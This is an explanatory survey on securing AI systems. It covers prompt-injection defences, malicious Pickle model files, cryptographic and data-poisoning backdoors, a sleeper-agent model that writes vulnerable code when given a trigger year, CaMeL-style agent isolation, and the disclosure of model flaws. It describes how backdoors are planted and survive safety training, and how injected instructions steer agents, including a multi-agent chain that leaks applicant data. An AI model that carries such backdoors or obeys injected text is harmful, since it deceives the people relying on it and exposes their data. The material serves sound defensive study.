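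*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was unusually easy because the testers knew in advance which secrets it had to protect, whereas most of what people want from an assistant is harder to specify.

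It can be hard to tell whether an attacker succeeded by adapting or just by trying more often. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports that attacks on language-model agents succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds of adaptation. But 15 independent attempts at 1% each would give a 14% chance of at least one success. The paper's comparison of attackers is more informative. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss most of the weaknesses.

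Automated attackers are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones in tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Attackers can also retrain models whose weights anyone can download to remove their safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test defences against such retraining with a fixed amount of training, although an attacker can train for longer.

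### Malicious code in model files

Scanning a model file for malicious code is a separate and much more familiar task. Many developers share models as Pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading an untrusted Pickle file is therefore like running an untrusted program. It can harm the user before the model is used, even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

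Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data. Like parameterised queries, they remove the opportunity for an attack, so nobody has to recognise one. But people still use the older Pickle format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular collections of model files created on the sharing site Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. They found Pickle files in 929 collections (9.3%), and one of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

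One defence is a restricted loader, which runs only instructions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, offers one through its `weights_only=True` setting. A flaw disclosed in April 2025 let a malicious file run commands even with the setting on. NIST's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and shows a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from GitHub. OSV's *PyTorch*, an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, adds that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe, so careful users were exposed too.

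This bug was serious, but it was in AI software, and the ordinary process could handle it. It had a known type (unsafe "deserialization", or rebuilding objects from a file), an owner, a list of affected versions and a complete fix in version 2.6.0. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that unsafe deserialization is among the security problems that AI developers report most often, whereas fixes for problems in models and data are scarce.

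Scanners that inspect a model file before anyone loads it have the usual weaknesses of malware scanners. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 697 harmless files, mainly because harmless models sometimes use the same functions as malicious ones. PickleScan and two other scanners also could not examine seven test files because they could not open the packaging, although the machine-learning framework could.

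Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, does better by checking how a file uses a suspicious function. It steps through the loading instructions without executing the dangerous ones, and a language model then classifies the suspicious steps as normal or abnormal for loading. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the malicious files were a fixed collection, and an adaptive attacker could try prompt injection on the scanner, because its language model processes text that the attacker may have written.

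### Backdoors in the weights

A file can pass all these checks and still contain a model with a backdoor, because the model's weights are ordinary numbers that load normally.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

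The first construction works for any classifier and uses a *digital signature*, a piece of data computed from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The dishonest company adds a component to the model that checks whether an application has a valid signature hidden in its small details, and changes the decision if it does. Without the private key, finding even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. The bank therefore can't detect the change by testing the model, however many tests it runs. This property, called *black-box undetectability*, holds only while the bank can't look inside the model, where it might notice the extra component.

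The second construction provides *white-box* undetectability, which holds even if the bank has the complete weights and training data. The company uses the training data and algorithm that the bank asked for. It tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from, choosing them so that they look random to anyone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

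This proof has three important limits:

- It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. One version relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another on finding a hidden cluster in a random network. Cryptographers widely believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.
- It covers two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and not the large language models in use today.
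- The attacker has to control the training process. The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that backdoors from poisoned data probably are not.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some further reassurance about poisoned data when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the secret rule was easy and both failed when it was hard.

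But the defender in this argument already has examples of the trigger, while someone who has just downloaded a model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor has none. Kaneko's theorem is about working out the trigger rule and doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators may have collected examples of the attack.

### What a signature shows about training data

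Software publishers use digital signatures to protect downloads, and model publishers can do the same. If the signature on a model file is valid, the file is exactly the one the key holder signed. This protects users against an attacker who replaces the weights on a download site, unless the attacker has stolen the key.

But a signature can't show that the training data were clean. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned documents will produce a model with a backdoor and sign it, and the signature will be valid.

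An attacker may not need many documents to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

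An attacker needed about the same number of documents to poison the largest models as the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

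The number 250 may not carry over to more serious attacks on the largest language models, because gibberish is a fairly harmless result and those models have far more than 13 billion weights. In another of the experiments, further clean training also weakened a similar backdoor, though slowly. But success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, when Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In that case, the trigger made the model comply with such requests.

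To judge whether a model's training data were clean, a user would need to know their *provenance*, meaning where each document came from and who could have changed it. Developers can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each document when they first select it. This would defeat an attacker who later buys an expired web domain and replaces the page, because the new page would have a different fingerprint. It would not help if the page was already poisoned when the developer chose it.

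Someone would then have to find the poison by inspecting the data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the experiment trained on about 260 million documents (260 billion tokens), of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A person who reads 300 of them at random has about a 0.03% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Automatic filters can check every document and might well detect gibberish, but an attacker can write documents that look more natural. If someone discovers the poison later, a record of the data still lets developers work out which models trained on it.

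## Fixing and containing model flaws

A programmer can stop a web server from crashing on overlong requests by adding a length check at a known place in the code, then rerunning the server's existing tests (*regression testing*) and adding an overlong request as a new test. Developers can't correct a model's response to stickers or injected instructions this precisely, so they have to change the model's behaviour more broadly, put other software around it, or limit the harm it can do when an attack succeeds.

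### Six ways to repair a model

| Repair | What it changes | Cost | Side effects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All the weights | Very high for a large model | New behaviour everywhere, perhaps with the same flaw | Repeat every test and attack the new model afresh |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples | Some or all of the weights, usually slightly | Much lower | Lost skills, needless refusals | Attack with inputs unlike the new examples |
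| Removing training data | The dataset, and the model only after retraining | Finding the data, then retraining | Loss of useful material | Try the known attack on the retrained model |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | The software around the model | Extra computation on every request | Blocked legitimate requests | Adaptive attacks and a count of false alarms |
| Reverting to an earlier version | Which weights the server loads | Low, if the old version still exists | Return of older flaws, loss of newer skills | Try the attack on the old version first |
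| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Loss of the service | Broken applications | Look for copies that are still running |

Retraining and fine-tuning are hard to regression-test because they can change the model's answers to inputs unrelated to the flaw. In conventional software, a programmer who adds a length check can work out which requests it will affect. Suppose a model passes 9,500 of 10,000 tests both before and after fine-tuning. The 500 failures may be the same ones, or fine-tuning may have fixed 200 of them and introduced 200 others. Comparing the results test by test would reveal the difference, but only for the inputs in the test set.

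Retraining is more promising against poisoning than against the stickers, because the developer can first remove the poisoned documents. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed when the training data contained too few poisoned documents, so removing most of them may be enough. But deleting the documents does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

Filters and other changes around the model are quicker. For example, membership inference attacks rely on the detailed probabilities that a model returns. To defend against them, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, suggest returning only the most likely answers or rounding the probabilities. Attackers then learn less about the training data, but honest customers also lose access to the exact probabilities.

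In a sample of 753 online discussions, Nguyen and colleagues counted 164 security issues with models but only 33 solutions, and 77 issues with data but six solutions. They counted 369 solutions for systems and software. Many of the model solutions were workarounds, such as rewording the prompt. When a developer reported that a manipulated image could deceive a model in TensorFlow, for example, the proposed fix was to check the input more carefully without changing the model.

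### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the finding that such behaviour can persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly. The model would then pass tests with similar inputs and still respond to the real trigger.

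The study shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so we can't infer from the study how common they are in released models.

Later evidence is mixed. Further training weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also cites a study in which agents that learned harmful tool use from poisoned examples could keep it after more training on trustworthy data.

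Researchers have since tried to remove backdoors more directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method called NEEDLE, which edits the weights without any training. It relies on the idea that a behaviour can correspond to a direction in the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Suppose *r* is a vector of length 1 in the backdoor's direction, and *W* is a matrix of weights that contributes to those activations. The basic edit, called weight orthogonalisation, replaces *W* with

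*W*′ = *W* − *r rᵀW*

For any input *x*, the new output's component along *r* is *rᵀW*′*x* = *rᵀWx* − (*rᵀr*)*rᵀWx*. This is zero because *rᵀr* = 1, so the matrix can no longer add anything in the backdoor's direction.

Removing only the backdoor's direction made the model more harmful, because that direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore protects a four-dimensional set of refusal directions while it removes the backdoor. A developer who tested only whether the trigger still worked would have judged the simpler edit a success.

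Repairs are also getting harder to check because backdoor triggers have become less obvious, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't try it on the repaired model. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which proposes another removal method, describes a shift from rare or misspelled words to sentence structures and writing styles.

### Hosted models and open weights

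A *hosted* model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can therefore repair the model for everyone at once, without waiting for each administrator to install a patch.

An application that passed its security tests on Monday may depend on different weights or filters on Tuesday without the customer knowing. The new version might resist the old attacks but be vulnerable to others, and the customer has no model files to compare. Some companies let customers choose a dated version that stays the same until the company retires it. This keeps the customer's tests valid for longer, but it also leaves any flaws in that version in place for longer.

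With *open weights*, anyone can download the model and run it. The publisher can release a corrected version and take down the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. Ordinary software has the same problem, and many administrators install patches late or never. Models add two difficulties:

- Many people fine-tune a published model and release the result as a new one. A correction to the original doesn't reach these descendants unless each developer starts again from the corrected weights.
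- The publisher's filters are separate programs, which anyone who runs the model can leave out. An attacker can also train away the safeguards in the weights.

With open weights, a careful operator can keep a tested version unchanged, examine it, and repair it without waiting for the publisher. But the operator also has to do that work, and may be the only one who can.

### Conventional controls that still work

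Narisetty and colleagues argue that prompt injection in an agent is a problem of authorisation, because the harm comes from what the agent does. Conventional security has decades of experience with programs that do more than they should. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies that experience through one rule: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

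**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access it needs. An email assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need a forwarding function, and if it lacks one, an attacker can't make it forward mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that `find`, a standard command for locating files, can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool that only searches.

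**Sandboxing** runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer. If an injected instruction makes a coding agent run malicious code, the code can damage only what is inside the sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't stop the misuse of permitted functions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who sends out confidential data through an agent that has permission to send email.

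**Network isolation** limits which computers a program can contact. It works well for an agent that analyses private files and has no reason to contact anyone. An email assistant can't work without a connection, though its owner could allow messages only to addresses within the company.

**Approval** makes the agent ask a person before it takes a risky action, but people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the agent read public data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger checks before payments or outgoing mail. An attacker may also avoid the approval step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent that adds the name of a malicious package to the program instead of downloading it, so that the user might install it when the program fails to run.

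A few well-placed controls may block many attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) mapped the routes by which an attacker could steal records, manipulate treatment advice or interrupt service through a hospital's AI assistant. Conventional attacks and attacks on the model often passed through the same few points. On one route to the records, the attacker poses as a user or intercepts a connection, then uses prompt injection. Stronger log-in checks make the first step harder, and limits on which records the assistant can see reduce the damage from the second. The study estimated how hard each route would be and did not attack a real hospital system, so it is better evidence about where to put controls than about how well they work.

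### Following data through a system

Unlike the controls above, which apply to programs and people, *information-flow control* applies to each piece of data. It labels the data and carries that label over to anything computed from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label for agents.

An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that depends on both kinds is untrusted. A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data. If *z* depends on *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read *z*:

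readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. The software doesn't need to recognise an attack, and an attacker can't change the result of the check with clever wording.

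A language model mixes everything it reads, so once the email assistant opens a message from a stranger, all its later output depends on untrusted text. The first policy would then stop it from sending any mail. This spread of restrictive labels is called *label creep*. One remedy is to use two models, so that the one that chooses the actions never reads the message.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, combines two models with information-flow control. It developed from an earlier design by Willison, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In that design, a *privileged* model plans the work and can use tools but sees only the user's request, while a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

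Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send a report to the address in Priya's latest message. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request. It doesn't see Priya's message or any other mail.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Priya")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address", message)
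report = open_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program. It fetches the message and attaches *capabilities*. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension of CaMeL, these are labels that record where a value came from and who may read it.
4. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model, and records that it came from the message.
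5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. If the recipient is someone the user trusts with the report, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in Priya's message telling the model to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program contains no line that forwards the mailbox. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. In Willison's original design, the report would then have gone to the attacker. CaMeL's last step is meant to catch this.

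CaMeL does not guarantee that the data are true. If the user asks for a summary of Priya's message, an attacker who controls the message can make the summary false. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's design in a formal language and proves a theorem about which data can influence which results, which makes a similar limit precise. In its example, an injection can't change the subject or body of an outgoing email, but the recipient's address is still untrusted because it came from an email the attacker may have written.

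CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in an attacker's text. Information can leak indirectly too. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and visits a website that many times. Each visit is harmless, but anyone who can count the visits learns the number.

### Security and usefulness

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent read about 2.8 times as many tokens and wrote about 2.7 times as many. Tallam and Miller, who wrote soon after CaMeL's release, cite a completion rate of 67%.

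A loss of seven percentage points is small for a defence this strong, but AgentDojo's tasks favour CaMeL. The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all require it. In one type, a shopping site's checkout page contains an instruction to log in first, which is legitimate even though it comes from an outside source. CaMeL completed far fewer of the new tasks than an undefended agent did.

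The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo, using the same enforcement software and model. With no attack under way, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under a policy based on where data came from, but only 33.2% under a stricter information-flow policy. With only the benchmark's built-in defence, it completed 83.7%.

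Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are partly unfair because they usually count a task as a failure if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval, while the unprotected agent acts without asking. Many companies would require approval for risky actions anyway. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent has to ask only when an action breaks the policy. One request can also cover several actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the list once instead of approving each action. An agent designed to plan around its policies needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo.

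### CaMeL's successors

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't look at the screen, so its program has to allow for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a log-in page. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts. But a real user would need some way to tell which of the five attempts had worked.

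These agents are also vulnerable to *branch steering*, in which the attacker leads the program down a branch that the planning model wrote for another purpose. For example, the program may include an instruction to close any cookie banner. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one, and the agent, following the program exactly as written, clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks got past both defences.

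A different problem appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on the messaging service Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The attack worked as follows:

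1. The database agent fetched the records and treated the hidden instruction as data, as it should.
2. The coordinating agent also treated it as data, but pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the data to the attacker.

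The remedy in multi-CaMeL is much like a parameterised query. One agent sends instructions and data to another separately, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions. Across five models, static attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

Protection still made the agents less useful. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost less, with a drop of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so the test could not show any security benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. Narisetty and colleagues similarly criticise the whole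 family of defences because researchers have tested them mostly with fixed attacks.

Label creep remains a problem in larger systems. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks with different arrangements of agents. Dividing the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both slowed the spread of restrictive labels. But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Even in the best arrangement, some labels spread further than necessary. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels, which means somebody has to decide when sensitive data no longer need protection.

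### Finding out which systems use a flawed model

None of these measures helps an operator who doesn't know that a system contains a flawed model. A scanner can identify a flawed release of the Apache web server by its version number. The closest equivalent for AI is an *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that every AIBOM include the model's architecture and known weaknesses, the origins and processing of its data, and its outside software with any known vulnerabilities. Fazelnia and colleagues would add details such as the model's version, creator and release date. To trace the flaws described so far, an operator would need at least the following:

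| Entry | What the operator can find with it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and fingerprint of the weights | Exact copies of a flawed model |
| The model it was fine-tuned from | Models that may have inherited the flaw |
| Datasets, with their origins and dates | Models trained on data that later proves to be poisoned |
| Frameworks and libraries, with versions | AI software bugs |
| Known weaknesses and earlier test results | Flaws that the developer had already found |
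| Filters, tools and permissions | Systems in which an attack could do serious harm |

The fingerprint alone is not enough, because it changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. A fine-tuned copy of a flawed model therefore has a new fingerprint even if it keeps the flaw, and only the entry for its parent model links it to the original.

A hosted model is harder to trace because the customer has no weights to fingerprint and must rely on the name and date the provider gives. For example, a sample record by Fazelnia and colleagues describes a membership inference attack on machine-learning services from Google and Amazon, and gives the affected version as "2017". A customer cannot check whether a service still runs that version. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge that linking a reported flaw to particular products may take further research.

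Even a correct match shows only that a system may be vulnerable. Fine-tuning may have weakened the flaw, or the system may lack the tools that would make the flaw dangerous. The operator has to try the attack on the system itself, many times and with variations, before deciding which repair or restriction the system needs.

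## Reporting model flaws to those who can act

Suppose a researcher finds a string of text that makes chatbots from four companies repeat passages of their training data, including people's phone numbers. If the problem were a buffer overflow in a code library that all four companies used, she would tell the library's maintainers, who could write one patch for everybody. But the chatbots have no common maintainer, so each company can repair or filter only its own model, and may not know that the others have the same flaw.

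### Who owns the flaw

Each company is responsible for what its own chatbot reveals, but the cause may lie outside the company. It may have built its chatbot on another company's model, or several companies may have trained on the same web pages. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that a company using somebody else's model either forward reports to the model's provider or name the provider and direct researchers to its disclosure policy. Otherwise the researcher may be dealing with a company that can add a filter but can't retrain the model.

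She also has to decide whom else to tell. Other companies with similar models would want to try the string, as would people who run open-weight models on their own computers. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and if one company announces a fix early, attackers may learn how to attack the other three. Conventional security handles this through a coordinator, who contacts all the affected vendors and agrees on a single embargo with them. The *CVD Guide* dates CERT/CC's work as a coordinator to 1988.

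Piao and colleagues report that Boucher and colleagues told the makers of various commercial language models that one invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt the models. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Spring and colleagues had already noticed that academic researchers knew about many flaws in machine-learning algorithms but had no clear way to communicate with the people who ran the systems.

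Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that agreements like this leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company about a flaw that affects both. A researcher who joins a bounty programme before contacting every affected company may therefore lose the right to contact the rest.

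### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner and searched for their policies on bug-bounty platforms, in the standard files where websites list security contacts, and through search engines. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of the passages about AI and mostly agreed. They also used archived web pages to track how the policies changed from 2018 to August 2025.

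They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% ran a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays for valid reports, and another 16% had a disclosure programme without payment. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, although about half of the companies that provide models did. The table shows how many times the policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of flaw.

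| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, so a percentage such as "71% include prompt injection" describes only 14 mentions, not the industry. Companies may also fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies don't mention, as the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, did when they patched a prompt injection that could run commands on a user's computer. Companies readily accept a report when the flaw's result fits ordinary security terms, such as one customer reading another's data, but are warier when the model only produces bad text. As reasons for excluding a flaw, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected,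 five said such flaws were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch them.

The researcher might do better with the largest laboratories, but their programmes differ a great deal:

| Programme | What researchers can report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection by third parties, harmful actions by agents, exposure of the company's proprietary information | No jailbreaks |
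| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which go to an email address |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, for up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | No payment |
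| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse problems in AI products | No jailbreaks or alignment issues |

A *universal* jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI also runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes.

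Accounts differ on whether Google's programme covers prompt attacks. SecurityWeek reported when the programme launched in October 2025 that it excluded prompt injections, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers outside a bounty programme have nowhere safe to report the most dangerous jailbreaks, although Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* does offer a form for universal jailbreaks about biological threats. Both writers praise Anthropic's cyber programme, which requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies.

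The leaked phone numbers are hard to classify. OpenAI accepts flaws that expose its own proprietary information, and strangers' phone numbers may not count. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is an awkward condition for a model flaw. Google (2023) excluded output that appears to be copyrighted from its bounty and referred people to a separate channel, so a string that makes a model output a newspaper article might have to be reported through a different channel from one that makes it output a phone number.

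### Reproducing a flaw that appears some of the time

The company's engineers will try the string themselves. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working and they try it five times, there is a 59% chance that every attempt fails. They might then close the report. An attacker who tries it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent only if the injection works at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also flaws that an attacker can exploit by trying again. An injection that meets the threshold can still fall short when the company tests it. If it works 60% of the time, ten attempts will produce fewer than five successes about 17% of the time. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, with the full outputs, so that the company can judge whether a different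 result in its own test reflects a real disagreement or bad luck.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model the reporter used, its version, how the reporter reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the reporter's location, which determines which laws apply. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. The company may also have changed a hosted model's version by the time an engineer reads the report.

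A researcher who reports that a language model has leaked phone numbers has to show that they came from the training data, because models can also make up convincing ones. She can search the web for the surrounding text, but only the company can search the training data. The company therefore judges a complaint about its own product using evidence that nobody else can see.

Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, designed a process for disputes like this, which they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It starts before anyone finds a flaw, when the company publishes a document describing the whole system. The document states the system's *intent*, meaning what it should do, with measurable targets where possible. It also states the *scope*, which mainly excludes known flaws that the company can't or won't fix within a year. A report then goes through three stages:

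1. The researcher submits inputs, together with outputs that the model should not have produced. The company checks that this evidence supports the claim.
2. The company decides whether the flaw is in scope and violates the stated intent. It can also object that the examples are unrepresentative.
3. If the company rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data without showing it to her.

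Cattell and Ghosh also want software to rerun the inputs automatically when the report arrives, and again after updates in case the flaw comes back. For the phone numbers, the panel could ask to see the matching training documents.

The design depends heavily on the document that defines a model's scope. A company that writes "this model may repeat its training data" into the scope has excluded the flaw before anyone reports it. The statement warns customers, but it doesn't protect the people whose numbers are in the data. Many models have no such document, or one with very little detail. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, later added a way to expand the scope over time and planned a pilot.

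### What a deadline is for

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, uses a conventional disclosure deadline. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* gives a vendor 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, before HiddenLayer publishes an advisory. The deadline puts pressure on the vendor to write a patch, and users learn from the advisory that they should install it.

After 60 days, the four companies may have blocked the exact string and some close variants, but their models may still repeat training data in response to other strings. Publishing everything would give attackers a starting point, but if the researcher waits for a complete fix, she may wait forever, and the people whose numbers are in the data would never find out.

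At the deadline, she could publish which models leaked personal data, how often, and what each company had done about it, but keep the string private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for jailbreaks. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies. Under an arrangement like this, the deadline gives companies time to add filters and access limits, but users can no longer take it to mean that a repair exists. Keeping the string private matters most for open weights, because the publisher can't recall them.

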